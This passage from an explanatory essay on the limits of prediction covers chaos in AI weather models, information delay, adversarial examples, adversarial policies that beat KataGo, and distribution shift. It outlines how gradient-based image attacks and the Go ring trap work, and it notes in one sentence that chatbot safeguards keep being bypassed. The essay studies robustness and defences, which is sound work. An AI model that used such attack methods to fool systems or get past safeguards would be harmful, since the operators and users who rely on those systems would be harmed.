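Another weakness of the hindsight test is that AI weather models may not reproduce the error growth behind the limit. Selz and Craig reduced the usual uncertainty in the starting data to a thousandth of its size and measured how far forecasts from slightly different starting points drifted apart. In a detailed physics-based model, the differences grew quickly around storms and affected large-scale weather after about two weeks. None of the six AI models they tested behaved this way for the right physical reasons. Some showed no rapid growth. In others, the growth came from numerical noise, which in some cases disappeared when the model ran on a different type of processor.

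If GraphCast leaves out the process that is supposed to cause the two-week limit, that would explain why its forecasts can get past two weeks. Vonich and Hakim reply that their forecasts matched the real atmosphere, where that process is present. They argue that if small errors always ruined large-scale forecasts within two weeks, no starting conditions should have produced a good match for longer. They suggest that small-scale errors may have only a weak effect on large weather patterns.

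The hindsight makes the reply less convincing. The adjusted starting conditions contained only about 1.6% as many values as the month of weather they had to reproduce, which makes simple memorisation less likely. But the weather on one day resembles the weather on the next, so a month of weather maps contains much less independent information than its size suggests.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute the missing butterfly effect to training data that leave out small, fast features of the atmosphere. They tested this on a simplified system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. AI models trained only on the slow variables, sampled at long intervals, predicted them well but had no butterfly effect. When the training data included everything, something like the butterfly effect appeared, and forecast errors became about seven times as large. *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?*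 (Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a related pattern in year-long runs of nine AI weather models. The stable models removed small-scale noise from their inputs, while the unstable ones amplified it.

Pangu-Weather appears to fit this explanation too. The version with 24-hour steps is useful for 9.3 days, while in a version with one-hour steps, errors grow in a way closer to the butterfly effect and forecasts are useful for only 2.0 days. But the one-hour version works from its own output 24 times as often, so its errors have more chances to build up. Selz and Craig note that its designers intended the shorter steps only for filling gaps. The simplified system is better evidence, because the researchers could also change its training data without changing the step length.

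If Hassanzadeh and colleagues are right, an AI model can learn how clouds usually affect a large weather system without tracking each cloud. This would make it better at forecasting large patterns but poorly suited to finding how far ahead a perfect forecaster could predict the weather. Neither side has settled that limit.

### Chaos and past progress

Critics of the chaos argument also say it proves too much. The weather was just as chaotic when forecasts were far worse than they are now, and someone at the time could have used the same argument to claim that forecasts would never improve.

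Such claims can be very wrong. For example, today's AI weather models learn from about 40 years of records and outperform the best physics-based models on many measures, but Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that forecasting from past data alone would take about 10³⁰ years of records. That estimate assumed that a forecaster would search the records for a day almost identical to today. A neural network can instead combine patterns from many days, and can even apply what it has learned about storms in one region to another.

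The objection refutes the view that chaos alone shows there is little left to gain, but the logarithm is still in the formula. Heninger and Johnson note that weather forecasts seem to have improved linearly, and they guess that this took exponentially more computing power. Such progress can continue for a long time, but each step takes more computing power than the last.

Forecasters can also make useful predictions beyond the horizon. Nobody can predict the weather in London on a particular day next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January. Heninger and Johnson accept that the statistics of a chaotic system are often predictable even when its exact path is not. The exceptions are systems whose statistics also change unpredictably and systems that can settle into several patterns depending on how they start.

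This affects how much an intelligent system could gain by planning far ahead. The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that intelligence matters more for short-term goals, because long-term plans depend on rules of thumb. They cite evidence from Sweden, where doctors, lawyers and economists have higher measured cognitive ability than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives (AI Impacts, 2023). The evidence is indirect, since politicians and executives may need other qualities, such as charisma. AI Impacts accepts that chaos reduces the benefit of extra intelligence but doubts that it falls close to zero, partly because finding good rules of thumb is itself difficult.

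### Facts that arrive late

A coin toss involves both imprecision and delay. Liberties' *What AI Cannot Do, Not Now, Not Ever* argues that AI can't predict the toss because of "the absence of essential information", not randomness. A high-speed camera could collect some of that information while the coin is in the air, but that would be too late for someone who has to call heads or tails before the toss.

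Cass Sunstein, a professor at Harvard Law School, extends this argument to politics and culture. In *The AI Calculation Debate* (2024), he says that AI could not have predicted in 2006 that Barack Obama would win the presidency in 2008, or in 2005 that Taylor Swift would become a worldwide star. He attributes this to the enormous number of relevant factors and the way people influence one another. He draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek, an opponent of state planning, who thought that accurate prediction of sufficiently complex systems was impossible (*Taking AI Ignorance Seriously*, The Regulatory Review, 2025).

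Harvard Law School's *What AI's good at and what it's not* reports that Sunstein praised algorithms for giving consistent judgements and for detecting biases that people don't know they have.

His examples are convincing if "predict" means "know for certain", since some of the facts that shaped the 2008 election, such as that autumn's financial crisis, did not exist in 2006. But if one forecaster in 2006 had given Obama a 2% chance of winning and another had given him 15%, one forecast could still have been better than the other. The examples therefore support the claim that forecasting error has a floor above zero, but not that current forecasts are close to it.

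Facts may take time to reach an AI system, the outcomes it needs for training may arrive late, and its actions may take time to have an effect.

#### A random walk

The error caused by late information is easiest to calculate for a random walk. Suppose a price goes up or down by 1 each day with equal probability, and no information available beforehand helps predict which. If a forecaster's latest information is nine days old, the best prediction is the price from that day. Nine independent steps have a total variance of 9, so the typical error, measured as the root of the average squared error, is √9 = 3, and no forecaster with the same information can get it lower.

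The error grows with the square root of the delay. Reducing the delay from nine days to one therefore reduces the error to a third, and halving the error requires cutting the delay to a quarter. In a chaotic system, each day of delay shortens the prediction horizon by a day. If a weather forecast is useful for ten days after the observations, a forecaster who receives them two days late can predict only eight days ahead.

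A language model that relies on its training data has a much longer delay, because that data stops at a cut-off date. If the price follows the same random walk and the model's information is 400 days old, its typical error in estimating today's price is 20. A live web search that finds yesterday's price reduces the error to 1.

Search helps much less with questions about the future, because it removes only the uncertainty about what has already happened. If the user asks about the price 100 days from now, the error is √500 ≈ 22 without search and √101 ≈ 10 with it. For the price 400 days from now, search reduces the error only from about 28 to 20.

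Fresher information helped reduce the error in the EIA's oil price forecasts. The agency's October update cut the likely error for the last quarter of 2026 from about $18 a barrel to $4, although luck played a part, since the agency had not foreseen that month's tanker attacks.

An AI system can't look up figures that haven't been published. For example, the US government releases its first estimate of economic growth about a month after each quarter ends, and then revises it. To assess the economy sooner, the system needs other sources, such as daily card payments or satellite pictures of car parks.

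Today's delays need not be permanent, because better sensors can shorten the time between an event and the moment a system learns of it. But with no delay and perfect knowledge of today's price, a system would still have a typical error of 10 when predicting the price in 100 days.

### Outcomes that return late

A forecasting system learns by comparing its predictions with what happened. If it predicts events a year ahead, it can't make that comparison until a year later.

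How much delayed feedback slows learning depends on whether the system can make new predictions while it waits. Suppose it needs 100 outcomes to reach a certain level of skill, and each takes 30 days to arrive. If it can make one prediction a day without waiting for earlier results, it will have all 100 outcomes after about 130 days, so the delay adds only a month. If it has to see each result before choosing the next experiment, the same 100 outcomes take 3,000 days, or more than eight years. More computing power shortens neither wait, although a better learner may need fewer outcomes.

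Records of the past can remove much of the delay. Developers of AI weather models don't have to wait ten days to check a ten-day forecast, because the ERA5 dataset already contains decades of past weather. Developers can similarly train a forecaster of world events on old questions, as long as the system hasn't already been exposed to the answers. This is harder for new kinds of events, which have no records to learn from.

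Late outcomes also limit how accurate a system can be when what it is learning about keeps changing. If customers' tastes drift like the random walk, and the system learns how they responded only after nine days, its estimate of their present tastes will have a typical error of at least 3. Responses from a million customers would let it estimate very accurately what people wanted nine days ago, but not how their tastes have changed since.

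### Actions that take effect late

Control can replace prediction only if corrections arrive in time. According to AI Impacts, the controller of a chaotic system must be able to act on the same kinds of disturbance that the chaos amplifies, and must do so faster than the Lyapunov time.

A standard result in control theory gives the same threshold for a simple unstable system in which a deviation grows at a rate λ. A controller that pushes back in proportion to the last deviation it measured can stabilise the system only if the total delay is shorter than 1/λ. With a longer delay, its corrections come so late that they make the deviation worse.

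A cleverer controller can remember its earlier actions and predict their effects, which allows it to cope with longer delays. But it can't cancel disturbances that it learned about too late. Suppose a random disturbance of typical size 1 hits a system every day, and any existing deviation is multiplied by a. If a correction takes effect n days after the measurement behind it, the last n disturbances are still uncorrected. The lowest typical deviation that any controller can achieve is therefore

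√(1 + a² + a⁴ + … + a^(2(n−1)))

| What happens to a deviation each day | Correction after 1 day | After 3 days | After 9 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| It halves (a = 0.5) | 1 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| It stays the same (a = 1) | 1 | 1.7 | 3 |
| It doubles (a = 2) | 1 | 4.6 | 296 |

The middle row shows the random walk again, with the same error of 3 after nine days. Delay hardly matters in a system that settles down by itself, but in one whose deviations double every day, a nine-day delay makes control almost impossible, however intelligent the controller is.

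Balancing a stick on a fingertip has the same problem on a shorter timescale. A person takes about 0.2 seconds to react. In that time, a metre-long stick that is already tipping roughly doubles its lean, which a practised person can correct. A 15 cm pencil's lean grows about sevenfold in the same time, and almost nobody can balance one.

A robot with a fast camera and motor can balance the pencil because it shortens the delay. But a controller cannot shorten some delays. A central bank that raises interest rates may have to wait a year or more for the full effect on prices, and a faster computer at the bank would not make shops and employers respond sooner.

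## Opponents who choose the input

Rare weaknesses matter much more when someone is looking for them. A gust of wind can knock over a pencil that a robot is balancing, but only by chance would it come while the robot's camera is blocked. A person who wanted the pencil to fall would wait until the camera was blocked before pushing it.

Suppose an image classifier is wrong on one input in a million. If inputs are random, the classifier is nearly perfect for most purposes. But an opponent who knows an input it gets wrong can send that input every time, raising the error rate to 100%. Engineers who design for random conditions care mainly about the average error. Against an opponent, they also need to know the worst-case error, which is the error on whichever permitted input is worst for the system. A minimax strategy minimizes this worst-case error.

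### Matching pennies

In the game of matching pennies, two players each put down a coin at the same moment. The matcher wins if both coins show the same side, and the opponent wins if they differ. Suppose the opponent chooses heads or tails at random with equal probability. If the matcher plays heads with probability h, the matcher's chance of winning is

½h + ½(1 − h) = ½

The h cancels out, so every strategy wins half the time, and more computing power or data from past games can't improve the odds.

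This is irreducible error in the strict sense, because only knowing the opponent's choice would help, and the matcher can't see it. But it depends on the opponent choosing evenly. Against someone who plays heads 60% of the time, the matcher can win 60% of the games by always playing heads. People find it hard to be random, and in the 1950s engineers at Bell Labs built machines that beat human players at this kind of game by learning their habits. An AI system can also protect itself by choosing evenly at random, so that no opponent can beat it more than half the time on average.

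The rules of the game affect the floor too. Suppose a burglar picks one of four doors at random, and a guard can watch only one. The guard will catch the burglar 25% of the time, however clever the guard is. If the owner bricks up two doors, the rate rises to 50%.

### How adversarial examples work

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a classifier give the wrong answer. Much of the research uses CIFAR-10 photographs, which each consist of 3,072 numbers (three colour values for each of 32 × 32 pixels). In the standard test, the attacker may change every number by up to 8/255 of its range (about 3%).

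Small changes can add up to a large effect if they all push in the same direction. Imagine a classifier that multiplies each of the 3,072 numbers by +1 or −1 and adds up the results. If random noise moves each number up or down by ε, most of the effects cancel, and the total typically shifts by √3,072 × ε, or about 55ε. An attacker who knows the signs can make every change push the total the same way, shifting it by 3,072ε. In *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, Fawzi and Fawzi (2015) likewise found a clear difference between robustness to random noise and robustness to an adversary.

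To attack a neural network, an attacker calculates whether raising or lowering each number in the image would increase the network's error, changes all the numbers a little in that direction, and undoes any change that exceeds the limit. The attacker then repeats these steps from the new image.

Adversarial training, the main defence, uses the same attack while the network is learning. It tries to minimise

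average over images of (maximum loss over the permitted changes)

The network therefore trains on the worst version of each image that the attack can find. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) say in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that with the usual ten attack steps, each round of training takes nine times as much computation as normal.

### Proofs that adversarial examples are unavoidable

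Many early defences failed against new attacks soon after publication. Researchers began to ask whether any defence could work, and some found an answer in the geometry of spaces with many dimensions.

Suppose someone paints the southern hemisphere of a globe red, then extends the paint past the equator by a tenth of the globe's radius. The red area grows from 50% of the surface to 55%. On a sphere in 500 dimensions, the same extension brings the red area to at least 95%, and in 3,072 dimensions it leaves less than one part in seven million unpainted. This happens because almost all the surface of such a sphere lies close to the equator, whichever equator you choose.

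By the isoperimetric inequality, any other region that covers half the sphere grows at least as much as a hemisphere when extended by the same distance. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) applies this to classifiers. If a classifier gives a certain label to no more than half the sphere, the points with other labels cover at least half. Extending that region by a short distance covers nearly the whole sphere, so nearly every point with the label is close to a point with a different one. This holds for any shape of boundary, so a better classifier would have the same limitation.

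For a random example of the class, the probability that the classifier already gets it wrong, or would after a change of size ε, is at least

1 − V √(π/8) e^(−(n − 1)ε²/2)

Here n is the number of dimensions, and V compares the densest part of the class with an even spread over the sphere. If the class is evenly spread, V is 1, and with 500 dimensions and a change of 0.1 the probability is at least 95%. But if V is 20, the formula gives a number below zero, so it doesn't guarantee anything.

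The proof is also weaker for images, because their values lie between fixed limits, so they lie in a cube instead of on a sphere. With the standard CIFAR-10 change of 8/255 per value, the basic formula for the cube gives a negative number even for an evenly spread class. Shafahi and colleagues give a tighter formula that can help when a class fills only a small part of the cube, but it also only works if the class is not very concentrated.

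#### Two spheres

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, tested the geometry on an artificial task. The task was to classify points in 500 dimensions as lying on a sphere of radius 1 or one of radius 1.3. A neural network trained on 50 million points made no errors on 20 million test points. But when the researchers searched the inner sphere for errors, they found them at an average distance of only 0.18 from a random starting point. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

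They proved that if a classifier is correct on a share p of the inner sphere, the average distance to its nearest error can't be much more than Φ⁻¹(p)/√n, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative probability. This limit is about 0.10 at 99% accuracy, and reducing the error rate from one in a hundred to one in ten million raises it only to about 0.23. A system can therefore become 100,000 times more reliable on random inputs while an attacker needs a change only slightly more than twice as large.

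However, a classifier with no errors on these spheres has no adversarial examples there. Gilmer and colleagues found such a classifier by training a simpler network, suited to the task, on unlimited data. When trained on a million points, the same kind of network still had adversarial examples, although its estimated error rate was about 10⁻²⁰. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another method that produces a nearly perfect classifier from a modest amount of data. A point's position determines which sphere it is on, so all the errors are reducible.

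#### Images from a smooth generator

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assume more realistically that a generator produces each picture from a list of d random numbers, as some image-making AI systems do. The generator is smooth, meaning that a small change in the numbers makes only a small change in the picture. They prove that if no class covers more than half the pictures, most pictures are close to one that the classifier labels differently.

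How close a picture is to one with a different label, relative to its size, depends on d, the number of random numbers in the list. Suppose that changing the list by a distance of 1 changes the picture by at most 1. The typical size of a picture, measured as its distance from an all-zero image, is then about √d, and at least 83% of pictures are within a distance of 2 of one with a different label. That distance is 20% of the typical size with 100 random numbers and 2% with 10,000.

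To see how far real classifiers were from the limit, Fawzi and colleagues trained a generator on CIFAR-10. They calculated that an attacker could fool any classifier on a quarter of the images with changes of up to 10% of an image's size. In practice, changes of 0.2% were enough, even against a network that had been through adversarial training. Attackers who could use only images that the generator might have produced needed changes of 0.8%. The proven limit was thus at least ten times the networks' robustness, although Fawzi and colleagues think the true limit is probably lower.

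Gilmer and colleagues found a similar gap for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Their network got 0.7% of the digits wrong, and the nearest error was on average 1.3 away from a digit. They then constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1% of the digits but was on average 6.59 away. No known network makes errors in this pattern, but because the pattern is possible, geometry alone doesn't explain why real networks are so easy to fool.

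### Whether real images fit the assumptions

The proofs apply to every classifier, including human vision. If people can't be fooled by tiny changes, then one of the proofs' assumptions must be false for real photographs. For example, photographs could be much more concentrated than the proofs allow. A random set of 3,072 colour values almost never looks like a horse, so pictures of horses occupy a very small fraction of the possible images.

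Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) prove in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class sits almost entirely in a very small part of the space of possible inputs. The exceptions are trivial cases, such as always answering "dog" when nearly all the pictures show dogs. If every class is concentrated in this way and the regions are far enough apart, a robust classifier exists, but the proof doesn't provide a general method for finding it.

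More pixels don't necessarily make images easier to attack. Shafahi and colleagues enlarged handwritten digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical ones. They proved that with blocks two pixels wide, an attacker needs a change twice as large to fool every possible classifier. The image's size also doubles, so the attacker gains nothing. CIFAR-10 pictures vary in more complicated ways, and networks trained on them were much easier to fool than networks trained on digits enlarged to a similar number of pixels.

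In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured how far apart the classes are in four image collections. In CIFAR-10, any two training pictures from different classes differ by at least 0.212 in at least one colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1. An attacker who can change each value by only 0.031 can't bring a picture of a cat close to any existing picture of a dog. Yang and colleagues conclude that a classifier could in principle be both accurate and robust on this data.

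This is weaker evidence than it looks. Two unrelated photographs nearly always differ by that much in at least one of 3,072 values, so most of the pictures would pass the same test even if the labels were random. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a finite collection can't prove that all possible cats and dogs are as far apart as those in it. Small changes can also alter what a picture shows. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) cites an example in which changing each value by up to 16/255 makes a cat look like a shower curtain print. A classifier that ignored every change of that size would have to label the altered picture a cat.

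Shafahi and colleagues conclude that the question in their title, "Are adversarial examples inevitable?", is ill-posed. Every classification task has some limit on robustness to attack, but that limit depends on the data, what the attacker may do and how the size of a change is measured. Nobody can calculate the limit for real photographs, because their exact distribution is unknown.

### Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10

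Researchers instead measure robust accuracy, the share of pictures a network still classifies correctly after an attack. Most use AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. A better attack might find more errors, so the reported figures may be too high.

Progress has been slow but steady. *Auto-ART* (2026) lists networks from 2020 and 2021 with robust accuracies of 65.87% and 66.10%. By 2023 the best result was 71.07%, and Bartoldson and colleagues reached 73.71% in 2024. MeanSparse, a method from later that year, has a reported accuracy of 75.28%. Without an attack, the best networks classify nearly 100% of the pictures correctly.

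*VanillaBench* (2026) compares robust networks with ordinary ones of the same design and finds that the robust ones are 4.8 to 7.8 percentage points less accurate on unaltered pictures. An operator who expects few attacks might reasonably prefer the ordinary network. The CIFAR-10 networks in the paper's comparison have robust accuracies of 27% to 64%, well below the 2024 record, so they don't show the best robustness achieved so far.

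#### Where the record might level off

Bartoldson and colleagues estimated how much further robust accuracy can rise. They trained networks of eight sizes on up to 100 million artificial pictures of varying quality, then fitted a version of the Chinchilla formula with an extra term for picture quality. The formula predicts that robust accuracy would level off at about 90%, even with unlimited computing power and unlimited data of perfect quality.

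Three members of the team then tried to classify the 2,629 test pictures on which AutoAttack had fooled their best network, and got about 64% right on average. If people would also recognise all 7,371 pictures that the network got right, their overall accuracy would be 90.46%, very close to the predicted plateau. On the same assumption, OpenAI's GPT-4 would score 85.31%.

People failed because many of the altered pictures no longer matched their labels. Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of them invalid. Some were too unclear to recognise, while others seemed to show a different animal or object, and people often gave the same wrong answer as the network. Without the invalid pictures, the network's robust accuracy rises to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%.

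So the plateau seems to come largely from the test, which marks an answer wrong if it describes what the altered picture now looks like. Ishida and colleagues' estimate for CIFAR-10 had a similar problem with labels. If 90% is the highest possible score, about 16 of the network's 26 percentage points of error are reducible.

The two estimates of 90% match, but both are uncertain. One comes from only three people, all from the research team, and nobody designed an attack specifically to fool them. The other comes from a formula that has to predict far beyond the data. Bartoldson and colleagues used a little over 10²¹ calculations to train their best network, and estimate that matching human performance would take about 10³⁰. Mlodozeniec and Frei's warning that very different curves can fit the same training runs also applies here.

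If the estimate is roughly right, reaching 90% by scale alone is impractical, since it would take 25,000 advanced chips about 3,000 years. But Bartoldson and colleagues expect more efficient training methods to reduce the computation required. The practical obstacle is therefore the amount of computation today's methods need, and the image already contains the information needed for a better score.

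### Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak players

Go has simple rules, both players see the whole board, and programs learn by playing against an opponent that plays to win. These features might make it easier to build a robust system for Go. KataGo, one of the strongest programs, plays far better than any human.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to defeat the Go program KataGo. KataGo stayed fixed during the training, and the attacker could use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's moves. The attacker trained against weaker versions of KataGo first, then stronger ones. After training, it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, even though amateur players could beat the attacker.

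Its main method is to let KataGo surround a small group of the attacker's stones, so that KataGo's stones form a ring. The attacker then gradually surrounds the ring. KataGo doesn't detect the danger until it is too late, and loses the whole ring. People can learn this method too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo program without computer help during play.

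In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defenses, training a new attacker against each defended program.

| Defence | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
| Adding hand-made examples of the trap to KataGo's training | 91% |
| Repeatedly training KataGo against new attackers | 81% |
| Training a new program with a Vision Transformer, a different type of network | 78% |

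Some defences stopped the original attack, but none withstood a newly trained one. Most of the successful new attacks were variations on the same ring. The programs had learned to avoid particular versions of it, but had not learned the general principle that would have protected them from the rest.

Go has no hidden moves, so these defeats are unlike losses at matching pennies. Under rules that prevent draws and endless games, one player has a strategy that always wins. Even the other player should have little trouble beating an opponent whom amateurs can beat. KataGo's losses are therefore reducible errors, although they have proved hard to remove despite several years of work.

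Testers keep finding requests that get past the safeguards meant to stop chatbots from giving harmful answers. In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025) argues from Gödel's incompleteness theorem that some requests will always get past them, though a filter that refused every request would be an obvious exception.

### What defenders can change

AI systems can still be reliable where they have opponents, because a system that fails badly in the worst case can do very well on average. KataGo remained superhuman against people who didn't know the trap. If a system handles 100,000 requests a day and ten come from attackers who always succeed, the attacks lower its success rate by only 0.01 percentage points.

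Whether that is acceptable depends on the harm. Ten mislabelled holiday photographs hardly matter, while ten fraudulent bank transfers might cost more than the system saves. The number of attacks may also grow, because a method that works reliably and makes money will attract more people. Average reliability measured before an attack becomes known can then overstate reliability afterwards.

Defenders can limit what attackers are able to do, as the owner did by bricking up doors. Suppose each attempt to fool a system has an independent 1% chance of success. An attacker with 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, but one who loses access after five attempts has only a 5% chance. A bank can also require a person to approve large payments, so that fooling the system isn't enough to get the money.

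Limits on access are less useful if attackers can practise elsewhere. Fawzi and colleagues prove, under assumptions about images, that if two classifiers rarely disagree, the same small change can usually fool both. The attacker trained against KataGo also won a few percent of its games against two other superhuman Go programs that it had not trained against. A criminal with a similar system at home could make thousands of attempts on it and use only the most promising one on the bank.

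A classifier can also decline to answer when it is unsure. Shafahi and colleagues point out that their proof may not apply to such a classifier, because it assumes that every possible image gets a label. An attacker could still push ordinary images into the "don't know" category and make the classifier much less useful. That loss would often be worth accepting in a system that opens a secure door, since a guard can check the people it turns away, but a self-driving car on a motorway can't decline to decide what is in front of it.

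Defenders can also keep repairing their systems. In the Go experiments, each defended program stayed fixed while the new attacker trained against it, so the defender never got to respond to the new attack. An operator who notices an attack can train the system against it, and the attackers then have to search again. This doesn't guarantee that the defender will win, but it can make attacks take more effort than they are worth.

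It is less clear whether larger models will solve the problem. Bartoldson and colleagues found that robust accuracy rises with computing power, but their network with 79 million parameters beat the previous record-holder, which had 267 million, by about one percentage point. The smaller network had seen more training data for the same computing budget. On Gilmer and colleagues' spheres, the nearest errors were about equally far away for small and large networks with the same error rate, so size helped only if it reduced the error rate. Extra computation during play helped KataGo somewhat, but the attacker still won 72% of the games when Wang and colleagues let KataGo examine 10 million positions before every move, far more than it needs to be superhuman.

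## Conditions that differ from the training data

A system can perform badly on some inputs even when no opponent chose them. A hospital may run a diagnostic program that was trained on data from different equipment, or someone may ask a language model about events after its training. A distribution shift is a difference between the training data and the data a system receives in use. The error floors described so far are based on the assumption that the true probabilities are the same in both. When those probabilities differ, a system whose error was close to the floor in training can have an error far above it in use.

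In covariate shift, the inputs change but the right answer for each input stays the same. For example, a program that learned to find heads of wheat in photographs of European fields may have to find them in North American fields, where the varieties and the light are different.

In label shift, how common each answer is changes, but the inputs that go with each answer stay the same. Suppose a medical test is right for 90% of sick people and 90% of healthy people. In a clinic where half the patients are sick, 90% of positive results are correct. In a town where 10% of people are sick, only 50% of positive results are correct.

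In concept shift, the right answer to the same input changes. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) describes a test of eight language models on medical questions whose answers had changed as new evidence came in. The models often gave the outdated answer because their training data was full of older studies. Concept shift can disappear if the input includes whatever changed. For example, a question about what the evidence showed in 2015 has the same answer every year.

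### The scanner mark

Suppose a hospital trains a model to recognise a disease that half its patients have. One of the hospital's scanners leaves a small mark on the image, and because doctors send most of the sick patients to that scanner, the mark agrees with the diagnosis 95% of the time. A true symptom of the disease agrees with the diagnosis 85% of the time. If their errors are independent, the most accurate rule is to follow the mark whenever the two conflict, so the model learns to do that and is right 95% of the time.

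In a new hospital, the mark agrees with the diagnosis only 60% of the time. The model's accuracy falls to 60%, while a model that used the symptom would still be right 85% of the time. No rule based on these two clues could exceed 85% accuracy there, so 25 of the model's 40 percentage points of error are reducible.

The shift also damages the model's calibration. If its confidence stays at 95%, its Brier score rises from about 0.05 to 0.36, which is worse than the 0.25 it would get from a constant prediction of 50%. Unavoidable error alone doesn't damage calibration this way.

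Nobody can tell from the training data alone which clue to prefer. In another hospital, the mark might still be right 95% of the time, while a common medicine hides the symptom, so the symptom is right only 60% of the time. The model that used the mark would then be better, even though the training data would be the same. A doctor would choose the symptom because diseases cause symptoms, not scanner marks, but that knowledge comes from outside the data. Records from several hospitals could also help by showing that the mark's accuracy varies between them and the symptom's does not.

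Real models pick up similar marks. Laboratories stain and scan tissue differently. In *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025) tested whether ten AI models for analysing tissue images had learned these differences. They used 2,000 small images of five cancer types from five medical centres. From the output of a model called Phikon-v2, a simple classifier could identify the centre with 99.3% accuracy but the cancer type with only 83%. When Phikon-v2's output led to a wrong cancer type, the most similar images of that wrong type came from the patient's own centre more than 95% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The test didn't include a new hospital, so it shows why accuracy might fall there but not by how much.

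### A bound on error in new conditions

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved an upper bound on a classifier's error in new conditions. They call the training conditions the source and the new conditions the target:

target error ≤ source error + ½d + λ

The source error is how often the classifier is wrong in the training conditions. The divergence, ½d, measures how much the inputs differ between the source and the target. Any two rules that the model could have learned may disagree more often in one than in the other, and ½d is the largest such difference for any pair of rules. λ is the lowest sum of source error and target error that any single rule can achieve.

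In the scanner example, suppose the model can learn only two rules, "follow the mark" and "follow the symptom". They disagree about 18.5% of patients in the first hospital and 43% in the new one, so ½d is 24.5%. The symptom rule has the lower total error, 15% + 15%, so λ is 30%.

| Rule | Source error | ½d | λ | Bound on target error | Actual target error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the mark | 5% | 24.5% | 30% | 59.5% | 40% |
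| Follow the symptom | 15% | 24.5% | 30% | 69.5% | 15% |

More source data can lower the source error but not ½d or λ, because those depend on how the two hospitals differ and on which rules the model can learn. The full theorem also has a term for sampling error, which shrinks with larger samples from both hospitals.

The theorem gives a maximum error under distribution shift, so it doesn't prove that shift sets a minimum error. A high bound means that good performance isn't guaranteed, but a rule can still do far better than its bound, as the symptom rule does. The bound is also lower for the mark rule, even though that rule is the worse choice. Because ½d and λ are the same for every rule, the rule with the lowest training error always has the lowest bound.

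Developers can also change λ. If the model's input includes the hospital that an image comes from, the model can use the mark for one hospital and the symptom for the other, which reduces λ from 30% to 20%. λ also depends on the features that a model extracts from its inputs. *Joint Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) cites a finding that λ was much higher for a network trained to make the two sets of inputs look alike than for an ordinary pretrained network. Removing the differences between two hospitals can also remove useful information.

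### Predictions that change the outcome

Sometimes a model causes the shift itself, because its use changes the data it is meant to predict. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) gives the example of a disease forecast that leads to public health measures, which then slow the disease. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo and colleagues (2020) call a model performatively stable if it is the best model for the data that its own use produces, so retraining it on that data leaves it unchanged.

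Suppose a model forecasts each pupil's chance of passing, and a school gives extra lessons to pupils with high forecasts, so that a pupil's actual chance of passing is 0.2 + 0.6f, where f is the forecast. If the forecast is 0.9 for everyone, 74% of pupils pass. After retraining, the forecast is 0.74 and 64% pass. Repeated retraining brings the forecast down to 0.5. Half the pupils then pass, so the forecast is perfectly calibrated and further retraining doesn't change it.

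Its Brier score is 0.25, though. If it had answered 1 for everyone, 80% of pupils would have passed and its score would have improved to 0.20. Answering 0 for everyone would also have scored 0.20, but only 20% would have passed. The earlier formula for the Brier floor, p(1 − p), assumes that the forecast doesn't affect p. Here it does, and the score alone doesn't distinguish a model that helps most pupils pass from one that makes most of them fail.

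*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that a broad class of methods that keep learning from new data converge to stability, however people respond to the predictions. But as the school example shows, a stable model may not have the lowest possible error. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) compares stable models to echo chambers, because the data they produce never contradict them.

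People may also change their own data to get a better result. For example, *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes a hypothetical family that buys more books after learning that a model uses the number of books at home to predict a student's success. Unlike an attacker, the family isn't trying to make the model fail. In *Strategic Classification* (2015), Hardt and colleagues describe this kind of behavior as a game between a Jury, which chooses a rule, and a Contestant, who responds to it.

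A jury that expects this behaviour can sometimes correct for it completely. Suppose a college wants students who would score at least 70 on a test without coaching, and coaching can add up to 10 points. If everyone can get coaching, a pass mark of 80 lets exactly the right students pass, although some have to pay for lessons that teach them nothing useful. But if only half the applicants can afford coaching, a score of 75 could come from a coached student who would have scored 65 without it, or from an uncoached student who should pass. No pass mark is right for both, so the college would need more information, such as whether an applicant had coaching.

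Hardt and colleagues also prove that when people can change their data in complicated ways, finding a nearly optimal rule is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly in every case. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) extends this result to finding a rule that no small change would improve. Both results concern limits on computation in the worst case rather than limits on information, so a good rule may exist even if it is hard to find.

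### Old benchmarks with new data

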